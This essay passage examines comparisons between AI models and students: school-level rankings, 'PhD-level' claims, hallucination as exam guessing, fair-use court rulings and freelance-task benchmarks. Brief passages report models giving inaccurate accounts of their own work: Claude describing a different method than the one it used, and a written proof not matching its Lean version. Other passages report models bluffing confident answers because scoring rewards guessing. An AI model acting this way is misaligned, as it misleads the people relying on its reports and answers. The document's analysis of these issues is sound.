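The model must have had some sense of which methods were promising, rather than simply trying the enormous number of tricks it knows one after another. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. That is enough for many false starts, but far too little to try methods at random, because an argument can go wrong in countless ways at every step. Luck may still have played a part. The model failed to produce a result on about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it, and someone who sees only the successes may mistake a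 lucky combination of tricks for insight. OpenAI released summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't say how good its sense of promising methods was.

### Whether bad writing shows poor understanding

Idrissi uses models to suggest approaches, find counterexamples and prove things, and they have changed how he works. He still checks their output closely, because it can contain one serious mistake among a lot of sensible mathematics. He is "much less impressed" by their writing, which gives several paragraphs to elementary details and only a passing phrase to the key point. Tao makes the same complaint about AI exposition. Idrissi also has not seen much sign that models can build a theory or decide which results should organise a paper.

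Someone who understands an argument knows which step is crucial and would normally dwell on it. If a model's proof passes quickly over that step, one might conclude that the model didn't know which step it was, and so didn't understand its own proof.

That inference fails for people. Tao shows a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in notes from when Tao was young and "very frustrated" with it. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually he sought them out. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, says that he never wrote down his best theorem, except as a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a talk. He left another of his best results in a preprint that he never submitted, because he couldn't face cleaning up the preliminary sections. He says the hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts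 that made it easy to state.

The comparison with Bessis isn't exact, because he left out routine details, while the models write them out at length and pass quickly over the new idea. Another possible explanation for the models' habit is that they misjudge what readers find hard. Li and colleagues found that models were poor at estimating which exam questions people find difficult. A model with that weakness could follow every step of a proof and still explain the easy steps at length and the hard ones too briefly.

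The marks from First Proof are also evidence against the inference. Nearly all of ProofCouncil's proofs were correct, but it got full marks for exposition on four answers and negative marks on others, so a reader who judged by the writing would have underrated the proofs. ProofCouncil, which is built mainly on Astra, also cited earlier work adequately more often than Astra did alone. This suggests that some of Astra's missing citations were due to how people ran it and not to ignorance, though ProofCouncil could also draw on other models. In *IdeaTaste*, by contrast, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell short mainly in their ideas, so judging by the writing would have overrated them.

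A written proof may not match the argument a computer has checked. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who show that the Lean proof accompanying an earlier OpenAI result on fluids doesn't match the written one. Claude did something similar on a much smaller scale when it added 36 and 59 by one method and described another.

Questioning a model would test its understanding better than judging its prose. An examiner could ask which step of its proof is new, what would fail without a particular assumption, and whether the same idea solves a related problem. Bourgain could surely have answered these questions about his most unreadable papers. First Proof's referees couldn't ask Astra such questions, because each system got one attempt and no further interaction. If Astra had answered badly, they would have had good reason to doubt that it understood its proofs, although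 seven of those proofs would still have been correct.

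## Student comparisons in product claims, forecasts and courts

Most people are more likely to hear that a model is like a bright high-school student or someone with a PhD than to read one of Astra's proofs. Companies use such comparisons to sell models, forecasters use them to predict when machines will do skilled work, and judges have used them to decide whether developers may train on other people's books.

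### School levels

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ranked the company's models by level of education. He said GPT-3 had felt to him like a high-school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like "a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar ranking in 2024, with the same models one stage lower, in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a forecast of how soon AI would match human experts.

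| Model | Altman (2025) | Aschenbrenner (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | not ranked | preschooler |
| GPT-3 (2020) | high-school student | elementary-school pupil |
| GPT-4 (2023) | college student | smart high-school student |
| GPT-5 (2025) | PhD-level expert | not yet released |

Neither of them gave a rule for assigning levels, so we can't say who was right. Altman was describing how the models felt to talk to. One could test this by having people chat with students and models, without knowing which was which, and guess each one's level of schooling. That would show only how the models seem in conversation.

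Aschenbrenner gave more evidence, but of a different kind for each level. For GPT-2 he relied on its best output, including a paragraph about the American Civil War chosen from ten attempts, though he added that the model could barely count to five. For GPT-4 he relied mostly on exams such as the SAT, on which it beat the vast majority of high-school students. He called the comparison "highly imperfect" and said GPT-4's abilities were uneven.

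A child's school level is informative because a child's abilities develop more or less together. Any preschooler who could write a paragraph about the Civil War could also count to five. GPT-4 beat most high-school students at the SAT, but it couldn't have worked on a project by itself for a term, as many of those students do.

This matters for the forecast, which runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-4's training used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2's, and better methods made that computing perhaps 10 to 100 times as effective.
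2. That increase took models from preschool to high-school level.
3. By the end of 2027, computing and methods will together improve by about another 100,000 times.
4. So models will rise by a similar amount again, to the level of PhDs or other experts, and could do the work of an AI researcher.

The fourth step assumes, though nobody has shown, that school levels are evenly spaced, so that equal increases in computing produce equal progress through school. In August 2024, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the high-school rating of GPT-4 the forecast's first "leap of faith".

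The forecast has still done better than this criticism suggests. Aschenbrenner also extrapolated from test scores, which don't depend on school levels. He expected models to overtake experts soon on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions on which the best model then scored about 60 percent and PhDs in the relevant field about 80. Reasoning models overtook them within a year, and by late 2026 models had also solved open research problems. But a trend in test scores mostly predicts future test scores. Aschenbrenner used the school levels to get from scores to jobs, because a high-school student who keeps learning will one day be a capable employee. Evidence for that step has to come from how well models do those jobs.

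### What "PhD-level" could mean

A month before GPT-5's launch, Elon Musk called his company's chatbot, Grok, "better than PhD level in everything". Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, told the BBC that such claims might be mostly marketing, and that these systems only mimic human reasoning. Even if she is right about the motive, a claim made for commercial reasons can be true. And a physicist who wants a correct calculation may not mind if the system only mimicked reasoning to produce it.

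The computer scientist Lance Fortnow suggested that "PhD-level intelligence" should mean being able to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field (*What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?*, 2025). He based this on the oral exam in many doctoral programmes, where candidates answer questions about papers they have received in advance. He tried it on GPT-5 with two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a method for finding the shortest route through a network. One showed that the algorithm was optimal and the other that it wasn't. GPT-5's answers were a little more technical than he would have liked, but he thought it would probably have passed.

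This was better evidence than Altman's impression, because Fortnow had named a task and tried it. But he was only one examiner using two papers in one field, and he knew he was questioning a model. A reader of his blog pointed out that the newer paper cites the older one, which would have helped GPT-5 reconcile them. Another said that oral exams test understanding in people because people can't remember a lot of material without understanding it, though a model may be able to.

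Fortnow also said that a PhD requires significant original research, which language models mostly hadn't managed yet. One reader found GPT-5 as skilled as a good doctoral student in any half-hour conversation, but thought it fell short because it couldn't work on one problem for months.

The label "PhD-level" has since come to understate some of AI models' abilities and overstate others. The best models of late 2026 solve problems they are given that defeated specialists for decades, which is more than anyone expects of a doctoral student. They still seem worse than researchers at planning promising projects, which a doctoral student is supposed to learn. Chandra and colleagues' estimate of how long an expert would need for their physics problems is more informative, because it refers to specific work.

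### Two programming students

Ilya Sutskever compared models to students to explain why high scores might not lead to good work. In November 2025 he described two programmers to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. One spends 10,000 hours practising for programming contests, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career.

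A contest result depends on both talent and practice. If two students do about equally well, the one who practised far less probably has more talent, or what Sutskever called the "it" factor. He thinks models resemble the student who practised more, but to a greater degree, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He has heard that companies have teams who produce new training tasks, and he suspects that these teams take inspiration from the tests on which they want good scores.

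This is a good argument against reading too much into a contest score, which can mislead for the same reason that Koretz's vocabulary test failed once applicants had learned the words. But Sutskever went further and said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". To test that claim about transfer, researchers would have to give people and models similar preparation, then compare how they do on something new.

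He offered weaker evidence. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. Models also had much less economic effect than their scores suggested, but that depends partly on how quickly companies adopt them. It is also unclear what would count as similar preparation. Patel suggested that the text used in a model's initial training already amounts to 10,000 hours of practice. Sutskever said he didn't think that stage of training had any human counterpart, so it is hard to say which of the two students a model resembles.

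The later evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than a typical successful person on nearly every level, which is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's general claim. But although it led Epoch AI's combined index, it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at software engineering, as one might expect of a student who had prepared more for some subjects than others.

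### Guessing in exams

Language models sometimes state false things confidently, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and two colleagues, compares this to students guessing on hard exam questions.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A test taker with a probability *p* of being right can therefore expect *p* points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so guessing is always at least as good. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75 percent confident, and taking off points for mistakes. If the threshold is *t*, a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and the expected score from answering is

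*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75 percent, a mistake costs three points.

OpenAI illustrated the problem using the results of two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The last two columns show what each model would score out of 100 under different marking schemes.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Didn't answer | Score if mistakes cost nothing | Score if each costs a point |
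| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

Under the usual marking, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

This is the best supported of the comparisons with students, because it assumes little about how models work. Anything that developers adjust to get higher scores will tend to guess if guessing raises its score. The paper has less evidence that changing the scoring would stop the guessing, since the two models above differ in many other ways. First Proof did score a wrong answer below a blank one, and Siege left five of its ten problems blank, but the other systems may have responded differently.

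The comparison explains why training doesn't eliminate bluffing, but not why a model produces false answers in the first place. The paper has a separate, statistical argument for that. It argues that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, because nothing in the data distinguishes a rare true date from a plausible false one. A student asked for a stranger's birthday would usually realize they didn't know it.

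### The well-educated adult

People use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for very different things. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a graduate of the whole school system as its standard. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, from an established theory of human intelligence and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

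The standard is much clearer than a school level because it lists the abilities and how to test them. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Someone told only that GPT-5 was like a PhD-level expert would not expect it to forget the conversation.

The total score is less useful than the list. An adult who couldn't form new memories would have a severe disability and couldn't do most jobs, yet would lose only 10 percent of the marks. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The equal weights are a choice, much like MMLU's heavy weighting of law. The tests also may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person, an objection Sühr and colleagues raise about all human tests. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish their standard from economic usefulness, so a score of 100 percent wouldn't by itself mean that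 a system could replace an employee.

### Schoolchildren in court

Two federal judges in California disagreed in June 2025 about whether training a model is like teaching children to write. Both were applying fair use, the rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

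In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the case in his *Order on Fair Use* (23 June 2025). The authors had argued that training a model on books was like using books to train a person to read and write, and that they should therefore be able to forbid the model's training. Alsup accepted the comparison, likening the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer", but concluded that it counted against the authors. He reasoned that readers may have to pay to get a book, but that charging them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing would be unthinkable.

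Under the fourth fair use factor, the authors argued that models would produce a flood of works that would compete with theirs. Alsup assumed that this was true, but said the complaint was no different from objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works." In his view, copyright exists to encourage original works and doesn't protect authors from competition.

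In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the judge found that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping millions of pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The U.S. Copyright Office records the result as mixed.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the comparison in Kadrey v. Meta (*Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2025). He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" creating a product that one person could use to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He considered market harm the most important of the four fair use factors. A flood of machine-written biographies might not hurt Robert Caro's famous book about Lyndon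 Johnson, but it would probably hurt lesser-known biographies, and fewer people would then write them.

Meta still won, because the 13 authors who sued it presented no evidence that its models would reduce sales of their books in this way. The court regarded this kind of harm as "highly relevant" to such disputes, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Chhabria said that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

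The judges disagreed about whether the number of competing works a learner can produce matters under copyright law, not about whether models understand what they read. Alsup assumed that the models had memorised much of the books. Chhabria wrote, as an undisputed background fact, that language models "learn to understand language" from relationships among words, but he still rejected the student comparison. Evidence about book sales would help resolve the disagreement, but neither court had it.

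The comparison seems reasonable as an argument that learning from a book isn't the same as copying it out. It is much weaker as an argument about the market, because a school produces a limited number of writers who each take months or years to write a book. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, made a similar objection in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, and added that models can memorise works and reproduce them. That matters in general, but the authors in Bartz hadn't alleged that Claude gave any user a copy of their work, and Alsup said the case would have been different if they had.

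An appeals court has since ruled against Ross Intelligence, which trained an AI system on copyrighted summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a legal research service, to develop a competing service. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* on 29 September that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and that the use wasn't fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly and used the material for a very similar purpose. The ruling doesn't settle the argument about schoolchildren. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed the case wasn't about generative AI, which produces new text or images. Alsup had discounted the lower court's decision in the same case for that reason.

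The next important ruling may come from New York, where OpenAI has asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide a group of copyright cases without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in a brief opposing the request that OpenAI and the other defendants are wrong to rely on either of the California decisions. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, American courts had still not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work.

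A fair-use ruling is poor evidence of what a model can do, because a judge could rightly treat a model as a learner or as a copying machine for copyright purposes, regardless of how good it is.

### From exam success to job competence

A model's exam results don't establish that it can do the jobs for which people take those exams, though people often infer that it can. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, shows how wrong that inference can be. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the professional's.

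The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. GPT-5, which Altman had compared with a PhD-level expert two months earlier, succeeded on 1.7 percent. Agents often handed in unfinished work or files that wouldn't open, and short-answer exams don't test for these failures.

It would soon have been wrong, too, to conclude from this that such work was far beyond AI. Anthropic's November 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 gives the model a score of 41.3 percent at high effort, and puts Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent. Astra had made almost no mistakes on research calculations in physics, yet it failed nearly four in five of the freelance projects.

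The human success rate in the comparison is 100 percent by design, because every professional had been paid for the project in question. An architect given the animation projects would do badly. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 percent therefore doesn't make it equivalent to a freelancer who fails at three jobs in five. Someone who wants to use a model for one kind of work needs to know its success rate on that kind and how hard it is to tell good results from bad ones. A client can quickly see that an animation looks wrong, but may need another architect to find the fault in a floor plan.

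### From lack of understanding to inability

The opposite mistake is to argue that a model doesn't understand something and therefore can't do tasks that involve it. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the podcaster Lex Fridman the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He said no text explains this because it is too obvious, and even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. The following year, GPT-4 could easily answer questions about such situations.

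In September 2025, a reader of Fortnow's post made a similar argument about mathematics. The reader wrote that language models can't reason about rotations, that nobody can do group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, without such reasoning, and that it was therefore insane to say the models solve mathematical problems. A little over a year later, OpenAI's model had fully solved more than 200 open problems. Bender and Koller had earlier used their octopus thought experiment to make a similar forecast about bears.

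These arguments have the same form:

1. The model doesn't understand *X*.
2. Only something that understands *X* can do task *Y*.
3. So the model can't do *Y*.

The prediction that a model can't do *Y* rests on the premises that it doesn't understand *X* and that doing *Y* requires understanding *X*. People usually argue over the first premise, but the second is weaker. It is often true of people, who have few other ways of doing *Y*, but a model may have learned from text that describes thousands of similar situations, or may use a method that no student would. If the model then does *Y*, the prediction was wrong, but we can't tell from the success alone which premise was false.

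Some failed predictions did not rest on this argument. The researchers who released MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, wrote in 2021 that simply making models larger would be an impractical way to get strong mathematical reasoning, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Machine-learning researchers in a survey predicted minimal progress over the coming years. As Situational Awareness recounts, the best score rose from about 5 percent to 50 within roughly a year, and had passed 90 by 2024. The researchers who released MATH were partly right, since having models write out their steps contributed to the gains.

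Aschenbrenner's lesson that "you should never bet against deep learning" goes too far, because his examples are sceptics who turned out to be wrong, and he doesn't count the products and forecasts that disappointed. Strong models still miss simple visual questions that almost anyone can answer. A sceptic who has watched a model fail at a task has good evidence that this model can't yet do it reliably. LeCun's prediction was at least clear enough about the task for anyone to check.

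### What a sound capability claim states

A useful capability claim tells someone who might rely on the model what it did, under which conditions, how often it succeeded, what this cost and whom it was compared with. "PhD-level" leaves out all of this except a vague comparison group. Chandra and colleagues' results on theoretical physics allow a better claim about GPT-6 Astra:

| What to state | GPT-6 Astra in theoretical physics |
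| --- | --- |
| Task | Well-defined calculations that extend known results by known techniques |
| Conditions | Unpublished problems that experts chose and worded; web search; one attempt each |
| Reliability | 49 of 50 final answers right |
| Cost | Less than $3 per answer on average |
| Comparison group | Experts in the right speciality, who would typically need about a day or less, by the researchers' estimate |

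Each line limits what we can conclude from the result. Because experts had worded the problems carefully, Astra might do worse with a vague request from a busy colleague. The time an expert would need was estimated, not measured by giving experts the same test.

A score of 49 on only 50 problems is compatible with a true success rate of about 90 percent. Even if the true rate is 98 percent, a project that depends on 20 such calculations would have all of them right only about two-thirds of the time (0.98^20 = 0.67), assuming the errors are independent. If a model makes the same mistake every time, as GPT-5.2 did with the drone, asking it again won't reveal the error, as it could with an occasional slip.

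The cost of an answer should include the cost of checking it. If an expert has to spend half a day confirming a three-dollar answer, the saving is half a day at most. Lean proofs are attractive partly because a computer does most of the checking.

The comparison group should be the people who would otherwise do the work, with their usual tools and time. A law firm would learn little from the fact that GPT-4 beat most February candidates at the bar exam, since most of them had failed it before. It would learn more by giving the model and its own junior lawyers the same 50 contracts and having a partner mark the results without knowing which were the model's.
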